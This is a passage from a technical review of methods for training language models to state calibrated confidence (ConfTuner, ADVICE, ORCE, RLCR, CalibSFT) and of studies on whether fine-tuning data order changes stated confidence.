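The third step is the hardest, because nobody can observe the true probability that a particular answer is right. Lin and colleagues gave all arithmetic questions of the same type the same confidence label. Later methods set a label for each question, or train on whether each answer is right, without a confidence label.

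A fitted curve, such as one from isotonic calibration, can lower inflated confidence without retraining the model. Training is therefore most useful if it also makes stated confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, or if it works on subjects for which nobody has fitted a curve.

### Labels from consistency

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the most common one as the training answer, whether or not it was right. They defined the question's consistency as the share of the ten samples that gave that answer.

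Consistency was too high to serve as a label, because the models often repeated the same wrong answer. The researchers therefore replaced it with observed accuracy:

label = a(s) + ε

Here a(s) is the accuracy of the most common answer over all questions with consistency s, and ε is random noise of up to five percentage points either way. For example, if 200 questions have a consistency of 80% and the most common answer is right on 70 of them, each of the 200 gets a label close to 35%.

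To test the correction, the researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini on uncorrected labels. The table shows results on new questions from the same set as the training questions.

| Question set | ECE, uncorrected labels | ECE, corrected labels | AUROC, uncorrected labels | AUROC, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

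Across all comparisons, the correction lowered ECE by 0.27 and left discrimination unchanged, as expected, since it changes the values of the labels but largely keeps their order. The noise had no measurable effect on either score, but it made the model use more distinct confidence values. On TriviaQA, the model stated 81 with the noise and 12 without it.

The models gave the same answer all ten times on many questions. To stop these questions from dominating the training data, Steyvers and colleagues removed many of them, until the most common consistency level was at most 20% more frequent than the next. They did the same to the test questions from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA, which made the tests harder. GPT-4.1 mini's ECE before training (0.61, 0.75 and 0.41, respectively) therefore probably overstates its calibration error on an ordinary mix of questions, and the average reduction of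 0.57 is probably larger than a user would see.

Discrimination also improved: AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.53 to 0.76 on GSM8K and from 0.75 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. Accuracy hardly changed, so better answers can't explain the improvement.

### New subjects and new tasks

The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 mini on three unfamiliar datasets: TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA (medical questions) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). They also used a second task, in which the model is given two questions and must choose the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The training label was the question with the higher consistency.

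The table shows how well the model rated its confidence in single answers after each kind of training. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Test set | Before training | Trained to rate one answer | Trained to compare two questions | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.73, 0.18 | 0.63, 0.13 | 0.76, 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.75, 0.18 | 0.69, 0.27 | 0.79, 0.15 |
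| LegalBench | 0.58, 0.33 | 0.63, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.27 | 0.66, 0.15 |

Training on single answers improved discrimination on all three unfamiliar sets, but by much less than on the familiar ones. It also worsened calibration on TruthfulQA. The training data contained unusually few easy questions, so the model may have learned to state confidence that was too low for TruthfulQA, although ECE alone can't show whether confidence was too low or too high.

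Training on comparisons did not improve the ratings, or vice versa. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two tasks separately instead of drawing on one sense of certainty. The model may also have a common signal but learn to use it only in the reply format it was trained on.

Training on both ratings and comparisons gave better ratings than training on ratings alone, with AUROC higher by 0.03 and ECE lower by 0.04 on average. Joint training probably used about twice as many examples, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data. It improved Llama's ratings by similar amounts but made its comparisons worse.

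### A training set without low labels

The choice of training questions can make this method fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered a test on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and gave each question a confidence label based on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, he planned to keep only the questions whose most common answer was right.

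This left 1,107 questions, of which 87% had the 95% label. The model learned to write a high confidence figure every time. Its AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The result was a failure under the preregistered rules.

Cacioli then trained the original model on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control trained with the same labels shuffled among the questions reached only 0.501, so the gain came from the labels, not from practice with the format. This second experiment is weaker evidence than a preregistered one, because he chose the change after seeing the failure and used the same test questions.

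The rescued model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave at 5% confidence and 77.1% of those it gave at 95%. Its mean confidence and accuracy were both about 50%, so it was not overconfident on average, but its ECE was about 0.18.

The labels and the ordinary training loss together probably explain the two extremes. About 85% of the questions had either zero or ten correct samples. Suppose the model can't tell a group of questions apart, and 60% of them are labelled 95% and the rest 5%. The loss is lowest when the model gives "95" a probability of 60%. At temperature 0 it will then write 95% for every question in the group, although their average label is 59%.

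Some of the paper's other claims need care:

- Cacioli reports that the trained confidence kept about 77.5% of the discrimination of the ten-sample signal, which had an AUROC of 0.999. Since random guessing scores 0.5, the share of the improvement over chance is about 55%. The ten-sample signal also counts right answers, so nobody could use it without the answer key.
- Accuracy fell by about 7.5 points in both versions. The first version trained only on right answers, so the wrong answers in the second are unlikely to be the main cause.
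- Accuracy on MMLU, which was not in the training data, rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. A gain that large from confidence training on trivia would be surprising. The models' replies had different formats, and he read them with different programs, so some of the gain may be an artefact.

### ConfTuner: a proper score as the training loss

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid confidence labels altogether. Their method needs one answer per question and a mark for right or wrong. The model writes its answer, and the program reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible confidence figure i from 0 to N. The loss is the Brier score of each figure, weighted by its probability:

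loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/N)²

As before, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "50" a probability of 0.3. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642. If it is right, the loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.082.

Like a proper scoring rule, this loss is lowest in expectation when the model states the true probability. If an answer has a 67% chance of being right, the model minimises its expected loss by putting all its probability on "67". Ordinary training on the labels 100% and 0% would instead teach the model to write "100" about two-thirds of the time and "0" otherwise, so at temperature 0 it would always write "100".

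The researchers trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. They then tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and four other datasets. The table gives averages over all five.

| Model | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
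| Ministral 8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

The theory doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best possible loss. After training, Qwen still had an ECE of 0.421 on HotpotQA, the dataset it was trained on, while Llama's fell to 0.041. Accuracy also changed, mostly for the worse. On StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions, it fell by 4.4 points for Llama and 5.7 for Ministral.

Training took about four minutes on four graphics processors, while two earlier methods took 26 minutes and two hours. The benefit carried over when Llama, which had trained on percentages, had to choose between "low", "medium" and "high". Its average AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the original model.

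### ADVICE: making confidence depend on the answer

A stated confidence should depend on the answer it describes, but Kim and Kang found that models gave a reference answer only slightly more confidence than a plausible wrong one. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) argue in *ADVICE* that this weak dependence on the answer is a main cause of overconfidence. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each confidence figure. For most pairs of answers, these probabilities were nearly the same.

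Some of that similarity is appropriate, because two wrong answers should both get low confidence. With four options, half of all pairs contain two wrong answers. The researchers chose the pairs without regard to correctness, so the result doesn't show how often the models failed to separate a right answer from a wrong one.

In a second, more convincing test, the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless padding and asked the models for their confidence again. The untrained models still stated high confidence.

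Their training method starts with trivia questions that the model answers correctly and pairs each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. The loss has four parts:

- the ordinary loss on the right answer, to preserve the model's ability to answer questions
- a penalty if the probabilities of the confidence figures are too similar for the two answers
- a penalty if the right answer's mean confidence is not far enough above the wrong answer's
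- a penalty if the two mean confidences don't add up to 100%.

After this training, the models stated much lower confidence when padding replaced the answer. The table compares ADVICE with ConfTuner on MMLU, which neither method used for training. Each cell gives ECE in percentage points, then AUROC.

| Model | Before training | ConfTuner | ADVICE | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.9, 0.508 | 13.9, 0.582 | 8.6, 0.692 | 9.6, 0.687 |
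| Mistral-7B | 35.3, 0.515 | 36.0, 0.708 | 28.7, 0.627 | 21.8, 0.699 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.0, 0.501 | 11.0, 0.757 | 5.6, 0.659 | 11.7, 0.668 |

ADVICE had the lower ECE for all three models, but ConfTuner had the higher AUROC for Mistral and Gemma. The AUROC result is surprising because ADVICE trains the model specifically to separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper reports that ADVICE did better in 19 of 24 comparisons on unfamiliar question sets, but its results show 16. The comparison for Llama is uneven because the researchers used a published ConfTuner model that had been trained on different questions.

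Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, so better answers don't explain the lower ECE. However, every training question has one right and one wrong answer, regardless of the model's real accuracy. The loss therefore doesn't reflect how often the model is right, and training doesn't guarantee good calibration on a new set.

The claim about what causes overconfidence is also harder to establish than the benefit of the training. A model that states the same confidence every time can still be calibrated, so ignoring the answer mainly explains poor discrimination, and something else must explain why the stated confidence is high. Li and colleagues' ConfTuner experiments provide some evidence for this. When Llama had to state its confidence before its answer, that confidence could not depend on the written answer, yet training still reduced average ECE from 0.340 to 0.177.

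### ORCE: training the ranking

Training one model to give both answers and confidence can make the answers worse, as some of the ConfTuner results show. *ORCE* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses two models instead. The first writes the answer and stays unchanged, so the accuracy of the answers can't fall. The second is trained to read the question and the answer and state a confidence.

The researchers estimate the answer model's success rate on each question from repeated samples. They then reward the confidence model when its confidence figures rank the questions in the same order as these success rates. The paper calls the method "order-aware", which refers to this ranking and not to the order of the training data.

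The reward uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A confidence figure earns the change in this correlation when the program adds it to a reference set. Suppose the reference set has three questions:

| Question | Success rate | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 90% |

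The rank correlation is 0.5 because A and B are in the wrong order. A fourth question has a success rate of 70%. Stating 80% confidence for it raises the correlation to 0.8, so the reward is 0.3. Stating 95% raises the correlation to 0.6, for a reward of 0.1, and stating 50% lowers it to 0.2, for a reward of −0.3. The researchers sample several confidence figures for each question and use DPO to make the figure with the highest reward more probable than the one with the lowest.

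A ranking doesn't determine how high the confidence figures are. If the program halved every confidence in this example, the rewards would be the same. An earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning on the success rates sets the level and also produces the confidence figures in the reference set.

On MMLU, the method gave the best ranking for all three models and the lowest ECE for two. Each cell gives ECE, then the rank correlation.

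| Model | Before training | ConfTuner | Supervised fine-tuning only | ORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.170, 0.034 | 0.167, 0.409 | 0.068, 0.433 | 0.025, 0.477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.212, 0.198 | 0.088, 0.400 | 0.130, 0.390 | 0.034, 0.414 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.248, 0.010 | 0.084, 0.348 | 0.066, 0.316 | 0.073, 0.408 |

For Llama and Mistral, most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, and the ranking reward added a smaller gain. The method also worked on ReClor, a set of logic questions, after the models were trained on a different logic set. Llama's ECE on ReClor fell from 0.178 to 0.065.

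Stated confidence can match accuracy on average and still be almost useless for finding errors. On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, ConfTuner gave Mistral an ECE of only 0.021, the lowest of any method, but a rank correlation of 0.081.

If the answer model gets a question right in at least half of its attempts, the confidence model trains only on a right answer to that question. Otherwise, it trains only on a wrong one. This is a weakness because users will meet occasional mistakes on questions that the answer model usually gets right, and the training data contains no such mistakes.

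### Rewarding calibration in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train answers and confidence together if the reward depends on both. Damani and colleagues use the following reward in a method called RLCR:

reward = y − (c − y)²

A right answer stated with 90% confidence gets a reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. At 60% confidence, the rewards are 0.84 and −0.36. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% gives an average reward of 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27, while stating 60% gives 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36.

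If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c = p, and the maximum, p², rises with accuracy. A model therefore can't increase its expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, as it could under the Brier score alone.

The reward can only act on confidence figures that the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that this is a serious limit. When the researchers sampled replies to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%. The figures clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

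After Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, and it still used only a few different confidence values for each question. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath, a hard set, than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

Their explanation is that the training signal for each figure is proportional to the probability of that figure:

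gradient for figure i = πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

Here πᵢ is the probability that the model writes figure i, uᵢ is the expected calibration reward for that figure, and J is the average reward over all figures. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes 95% with probability 0.99 and 40% with probability 0.01. The gradient towards 40% is about 0.003. If the two figures were equally likely, it would be about 0.076, about 25 times as large.

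A small gradient makes learning slow but not impossible. The derivation also leaves out a training step that rescales the rewards within each group of replies and so changes the size of the updates. The experiment with Qwen is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice than the proof is.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Its labels combine the model's success rate on the question, q, with the result of the individual answer:

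label = 0.5 × q + 0.5 × y

If the model succeeds on 60% of its attempts at a question, its right answers get the label 80% and its wrong answers 30%. The average label is still 60% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%).

The researchers estimate q from 50 samples. Since 61% of the labels are exactly 0% or 100%, they draw the same number of replies for each label value, so that the model is trained on the whole scale. The loss covers the reasoning and the answer only when the answer is right, so the model learns low confidence from its wrong answers without learning to imitate them. This avoids the problem that led Cacioli to discard the questions Gemma usually got wrong.

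Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods on 16 question sets, while accuracy stayed similar. Balancing the labels changes the mix of right and wrong answers, so the proof that the labels reward honest confidence no longer strictly applies. The researchers acknowledge this and found in a separate check that calibration stayed about the same.

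### What trained confidence tracks

A model can fit some of these targets without judging its answer. The table shows each method's target for a question that the model answers correctly in six of ten samples.

| Method | Target for a right answer | Target for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Accuracy of all questions with the same consistency | The answer is not used |
| CalibSFT | 80% | 30% |
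| ConfTuner and RLCR | 100%, with a squared penalty | 0%, with a squared penalty |
| ADVICE | Well above the wrong answer | Well below the right answer |
| ORCE | The rank of 60% among the training questions | The answer is not used |

Steyvers et al. and ORCE set the same confidence target for every answer to a question. A model could meet that target by learning which questions are hard, without examining its answers. ConfTuner, RLCR, CalibSFT and ADVICE use different targets for right and wrong answers, which gives the model more reason to examine the answer, though the question's difficulty is still a useful clue.

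The ConfTuner results suggest that much of the information behind a model's stated confidence comes from the question. Training raised Llama's average AUROC from 0.595 to 0.643 when it stated its confidence before the answer, and from 0.592 to 0.674 when it stated its confidence afterwards. More than half of the larger gain was therefore possible without a written answer, although the model may already have had a likely answer in its activations.

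A model trained to state confidence can also rate other models' answers. Li and colleagues used ORCE models trained on Llama 3's answers to estimate confidence in the answers of two other models. On Mistral's answers, the ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.073 for a confidence model trained on Mistral's own answers. Similarly, Li and colleagues used ConfTuner to train Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings. These results suggest that calibrated confidence does not depend mainly on information about uncertainty that only the answering model has.

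What the model learns also depends on the subject of the training questions. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.041 after ConfTuner training on HotpotQA, but 0.231 after ConfTuner training on school mathematics. That was still about half the untrained model's 0.480, so some of the training carried over. The rescued Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.774 on new trivia questions but only 0.616 on MMLU.

Two controls help to show what a model has learned. Training a copy on shuffled labels, as Cacioli did, shows how much of the gain comes from the format alone. The other control is to train a simple predictor that is given only the question, and compare its AUROC with that of the stated confidence. If the two are equal, the training may have taught the model only which kinds of question are hard. Its confidence could then be unreliable on subjects where hard questions have different features, and too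 high when it gets an easy question wrong.

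## How the order of fine-tuning data changes confidence

No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a language model on inductive and deductive examples in different orders and then measured its stated confidence. The idea that the order might matter comes from a study of people. The closest experiments on language models sorted their training data by difficulty and measured accuracy or token probabilities instead of stated confidence.

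### The human study

In the 2018 preprint *Decoupling between causal understanding and awareness during learning and inference*, Lee, Kralik and colleagues taught people a chain of causes and effects based on cancer biology. Chemicals such as "seroc" cause tumours, which have further effects. Some people learned systematically, while others had the different kinds of experience mixed together. The researchers also compared inductive experience followed by deductive experience with the reverse order.

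Systematic learning worked better than mixed learning. The researchers also found "some evidence" that people who had the inductive part first were better at one-shot generalisation (handling a new kind of problem after a single example). People who had the deductive part first were overconfident.

Lee and colleagues suggest that this second group was probably unaware of the inductive part of the task. Perhaps someone who already knows the rules treats the later cases as more practice in applying them, and does not notice that the cases also require guesses about something the rules leave open.

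A simpler explanation is that the group was less accurate, which would make it more overconfident even if the order of the data had no effect on its confidence.

The people who succeeded at one-shot generalisation were less confident. Lee and colleagues see this as healthy scepticism, since one example is rarely enough to establish a rule. But it also made confidence a poor guide to who had understood the task.

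Another human study shows how large the effect of order on accuracy can be. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, people had to work out how one object changes another. The intended rule was to multiply by the number of stripes on the first object and subtract its number of spots. People who learned the part about stripes first gave answers that matched the full rule 44.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for people who started with the full rule. If both groups had been equally sure of their answers, the second group would have been more overconfident by 22 percentage points.

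### A toy model of recency

Language models might show the opposite pattern, with the last block of training items influencing stated confidence the most, as in the earlier arithmetic example. A toy model that extends this example, again with invented numbers, shows how much the result depends on the training method.

Suppose every training item has a tone, meaning the confidence with which it is written. Rule items sound 95% sure and case items 70%. The model starts out stating 80% for every question, and each item moves that figure 1% of the way towards the item's tone, t:

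c (new) = c (old) + 0.01 × (t − c (old))

After 200 items with the same tone, the distance between the stated figure and that tone has shrunk to 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134 of what it was. If the model trains on 200 cases and then 200 rules, its stated confidence changes as follows:

- after the cases: 70 + 0.134 × (80 − 70) = 71.3%
- after the rules: 95 + 0.134 × (71.3 − 95) = 91.8%

With the rules first, it rises to 93.0% and then falls to 73.1%. If rules and cases alternate, it ends at about 82%. The same 400 items therefore produce final figures almost 19 points apart. In general, for two blocks of equal length, the difference is:

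difference = (rule tone − case tone) × (1 − r)²

Here r is the share of the distance that remains after one block, so the difference is 25 × 0.866² = 18.7 points.

This result depends heavily on the step size. If each item moves the figure by only 0.1% of the distance, r is 0.819 and the difference shrinks to 0.8 points. Order hardly matters at that step size because neither block changes the model much.

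A falling learning rate can reverse the result. Developers often lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, which falls slowly, then faster, then levels off near zero. If the step size in the toy model follows this curve from 1% to zero over the 400 items, the model takes much larger steps on the first block than on the second. The table shows how much each part of the model's history contributes to its final stated confidence.

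| Step size | Starting figure | First block | Last block | Confidence, rules last | Confidence, cases last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 2% | 12% | 87% | 91.8% | 73.1% |
| 0.1% throughout | 67% | 15% | 18% | 81.2% | 80.4% |
| From 1% to zero (cosine) | 13% | 56% | 31% | 79.0% | 85.4% |

With the cosine curve, the first block has more influence, so the model ends up more confident if it starts with the rules. The last items therefore do not always count most in fine-tuning, even in a model this simple.

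The toy model also assumes that stated confidence is the same for every kind of question. Suppose instead that the model keeps separate figures for rule questions and case questions, and that each training item changes only the figure for its own kind. At a constant step size of 1%, it would end at 93.0% on rule questions and 71.3% on case questions in either order. Order affects stated confidence only if the tone of one kind of item carries over to questions of the other kind.

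### Two rival predictions

The human result and the toy model with constant steps make opposite predictions about which order leads to higher confidence.

| Order | People in the study by Lee and colleagues | Toy model, constant 1% steps | Toy model, cosine curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, then cases | Overconfident | 73.1% | 85.4% |
| Cases, then rules | Some evidence of better one-shot generalisation | 91.8% | 79.0% |

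The two predictions rest on different assumptions. The explanation that Lee and colleagues suggest requires a learner who remembers the rules and uses them to interpret later cases. The learner's confidence comes from a sense, justified or not, of having understood the task. The toy model copies the tone of its training items without understanding them, and later items gradually replace the influence of earlier ones.

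A model could also show the human pattern without having a sense of understanding. In experiments by Wang, Shi and colleagues, training a model on science answers it already knew raised its token probabilities without making it more accurate. If a model learns the rules first, it can probably answer many of the later cases before training on them. Training on these known cases could then make the model more confident without improving its answers.

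The same could happen in the other order, since a model that has learned from cases may already be able to answer some of the rule items. But the effect would probably be weaker, because a few cases are often consistent with several rules, while a clear rule determines the answer to every case it covers. This mechanism is untested for inductive and deductive data, and for stated confidence.

Several of these effects could also partly cancel each other out. For example, if a data order raised both a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, the model's overconfidence might hardly change.

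### Mathematics problems sorted by difficulty

The closest experiment on a language model is about curriculum learning, which means arranging training data by difficulty, usually from easy to hard. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 3 4B on 20,000 mathematics problems. They changed only the order of the problems, sorting them in one direction or the other, or shuffling them.

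They sorted the problems in several ways. Some measures described the problem, such as the number of reasoning steps it needs. Others came from the token probabilities of the model's own answers before training. For Llama, the researchers then checked how five of these internal measures had changed after training, using 200 problems from each of five test sets. Three of the five are the most useful here:

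- *Sequence perplexity* is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer. An answer with a geometric mean of 0.6 has a perplexity of 1.67, and lower values mean higher confidence.
- *Token perplexity* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the five most likely tokens at each step. Lower values again mean higher confidence.
- The *logit gap* is the average difference between the log probabilities of the two most likely tokens. If these have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the gap is ln(0.8 / 0.1) = 2.1. If they have 0.5 and 0.4, it is 0.2. Here higher values mean higher confidence.

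On all three measures, Llama ended up more confident when it started with the problems it was already most confident about than when it started with those it was least confident about.

The paper's own summary, that "forward" curricula produce more cautious models and "reverse" curricula more confident ones, fits the results for logit gap but not for perplexity, where the forward order led to higher confidence. "Forward" here means sorting from low values to high ones. This puts the problems the model is most confident about first when sorting by perplexity, but last when sorting by logit gap.

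The results for the other two measures, both based on entropy, are less clear. Jia and colleagues report the opposite effect for the total entropy of an answer, but they explain it by saying that starting with uncertain problems made the model more uncertain, which would be the same effect as before. Total entropy can also rise just because the model writes a longer answer. Jia and colleagues do not discuss the direction of the effect for entropy per token.

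The next table shows whether Llama's accuracy changed along with its confidence. The figures are averages over the five test sets, calculated from the paper's results.

| Sorted by | Accuracy, most confident problems first | Accuracy, least confident problems first |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence perplexity | 52.5% | 48.4% |
| Token perplexity | 51.5% | 52.2% |
| Logit gap | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The two orders led to almost the same accuracy with token perplexity and the logit gap, so better answers probably don't explain the higher confidence. This is the best evidence that the order of fine-tuning data can change a model's confidence without changing how often it is right. But it doesn't show overconfidence, because neither measure gives a probability of being right to compare with accuracy, and the researchers did not calculate a calibration score.

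### What the mathematics results say about recency

Llama ended up closer to the problems it saw first, which fits the toy model with a falling step size better than the one with constant steps. Jia and colleagues used a learning rate that rose during a short warm-up and then fell along a cosine curve.

There are three reasons not to treat this as a test of the toy model. First, the researchers trained for three epochs and do not say whether they repeated the sorted order in each one. If they did, the easiest problems in the second epoch came straight after the hardest ones in the first, which makes the distinction between "first" and "last" less clear.

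They also kept the copy of the model with the lowest validation loss, measured every 25 steps. That copy may come from before the end of training, and from a different point for each order, so the two models being compared may not have seen the same data.

The most important difference from the toy model is that the mathematics problems did not vary in tone. The researchers sorted them by how confident Llama was in its own answers before training, and the training answers were ordinary worked solutions. In the toy model, rules and cases have different effects because their writers expressed different levels of confidence. Sorting mathematics problems can show that order matters, but not whether a model adopts the tone of the last data it was trained on.

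### How much order can change accuracy

Data order can also change overconfidence by changing accuracy. When Jia and colleagues sorted the problems by number of reasoning steps, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 60.4% with the shortest solutions first and 70.9% with the longest first. Its accuracy was 62.5% when the problems were shuffled.

Some of these differences are probably noise. Each test set had 512 problems, which gives a margin of error of up to about six points on the difference between two models, not counting random variation between training runs. The researchers report a single result for each setting.

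They also tried a coarser method, dividing the problems into three groups by difficulty and shuffling the problems within each group. This makes it possible to check how stable the effects are. The table gives Llama's accuracy on GSM8K.

| Sorted by | Method | Low values first | High values first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | Fully sorted | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Reasoning steps | Three groups | 64.3% | 69.9% |
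| Complexity of symbols | Fully sorted | 65.0% | 64.9% |
| Complexity of symbols | Three groups | 68.0% | 58.4% |

Starting with long solutions helps with both methods, though less with groups. For symbol complexity, however, the difference grew from 0.1 points to almost ten with groups. If order had a large and stable effect, shuffling within the groups should not have changed the result this much.

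The accuracy tables also probably contain at least one error. Mistral's five results for problems sorted from low to high success rate are identical to its results for problems sorted by how much its success varied. Two different orders are unlikely to produce the same accuracy, to two decimal places, on five test sets.

Jia and colleagues conclude that no order is best for every model and task, and their results support this. When they sorted by logit gap, starting with the highest-confidence problems gave higher accuracy on all five test sets for Gemma, but on only two for Mistral and three for Llama. They nevertheless describe the advantage of that order as consistent.

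### Logic problems in three stages

In a second study, *Fine-Tuning Sample Order Matters in Propositional Logical Question-Answering* (AAAI 2026), Cheng, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B on propositional logic problems, but measured only accuracy. Each problem has a list of facts and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the facts prove the hypothesis, disprove it or leave its truth unknown.

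A language model translated each problem into logical symbols. DeepSeek then wrote a step-by-step proof and scored the problem's complexity, with higher scores for longer chains of reasoning. The researchers divided the problems into easy, medium and hard sets and trained the models on each set in turn. They compared the results with those from ordinary single-stage fine-tuning.

Training in stages gave higher accuracy in all twelve comparisons, but only two of the gains were clearly larger than the stated margins of error. Llama's score on HellaSwag rose from 72.9% to 77.2%, and Ministral's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 7.4% to 14.4%. The paper reports the second gain as a 95% improvement, which is correct in relative terms, but the model still got about six in seven problems wrong.

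These results don't show that the order caused the gains, because Cheng and colleagues did not train a model from hard to easy, or on three shuffled sets in three stages. Splitting training into stages can change more than the order of the data. For example, if the learning rate restarts at its full value in each stage, the last stage has much more influence than the end of a single run.

The study also has no inductive examples, so it can't show what happens when the order of rules and cases is reversed. Its data would still be useful for studying confidence, because the "unknown" answers mark problems where the facts don't justify a conclusion. A model that became overconfident during training might choose "proved" or "disproved" more often on those problems, even if nobody asked it for a percentage.

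### The same examples in a prompt and in training

Results from varying the order of examples in a prompt may not apply to fine-tuning, although testing order this way takes much less compute. A model has access to all the examples in a prompt while it answers, so it can respond to the order itself. During fine-tuning, it processes examples one at a time or in small batches, and their order affects it only through successive updates to its parameters.

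In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly on Llama 3 8B. They used pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, each labelled with one of two made-up words, "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line divided the two classes, and the model had to work out where it lay. The researchers put the labelled pairs in the prompt in one version, and fine-tuned the model on the same pairs in the same order in the other. They then tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs.

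Fine-tuning the model and putting examples in its prompt led to similar accuracy, but the model was consistently more confident after fine-tuning. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the more likely label and compared it for one pair of runs. The higher confidence could improve calibration if the model was underconfident with the examples in the prompt, and worsen it otherwise.

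The order of examples within the prompt could have an extreme effect. When the two labels alternated strictly, the model continued the pattern for every new pair of numbers, and even for pairs whose correct labels were in the prompt. This happened in all ten sets of examples that the researchers tried. A less regular pattern that repeated after eight labels had little or no effect on accuracy.

Confavreux and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model can either apply a rule about the numbers or follow the sequence of labels, and that it follows the sequence when the sequence is obvious. Fine-tuning on alternating labels need not have this effect, because the model doesn't normally see the earlier labels when it predicts the next one. Alternating rules and cases could therefore be harmless in training but create a misleading pattern in a prompt.

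Confavreux and colleagues report that earlier research found examples near the beginning of a prompt can have as disproportionate an influence as those near the end, so prompts do not show a simple recency effect either. Therefore, even if the first piece of evidence in a prompt were found to affect a model's confidence most, that would not show that the first block of training data does.

Order can also vary within a single training item. The earlier deductive example about parcels states the rule first, so the model can use it when it predicts that parcel 592 will go by sea. If the rule comes last, the model has to predict the answer without it:

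Parcel 592 will go by sea, because even-numbered parcels go by sea and odd-numbered ones go by air.

A training item can state a rule before the answer or after it, and both versions contain the same information. The first trains the model to apply a rule it has been given, while the second trains it to recall the rule or guess the answer, and then to justify it. The second might encourage a model to commit to an answer before it has a reason to be sure. Researchers who move the rules from the beginning of the training data to the end should therefore leave the wording inside each item unchanged, or they won't know which kind of order affected the model's confidence.

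## How to test inductive against deductive order

To test whether the order of inductive and deductive examples changes a model's stated confidence, a small team could fine-tune one open model many times on the same invented material. This design is untested, and its numbers are starting points.

The closest precedent is *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026), which trained models on two data sources one after the other, in both orders. The examples, number of steps and random seed were the same for both orders, and a third version shuffled the examples together. The study measured accuracy, not confidence. Its results also show that order effects are hard to predict, since of seven predicted effects, three appeared, three were too small to tell from zero and one went the other way.

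### Invented rules and matched items

The rules should be invented, so that the model can't answer from prior knowledge. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by making the plus sign mean multiplication. Models often fell back on ordinary arithmetic, which happened to give the right answer about 20% of the time. Rules about invented objects avoid this problem because there is no ordinary answer.

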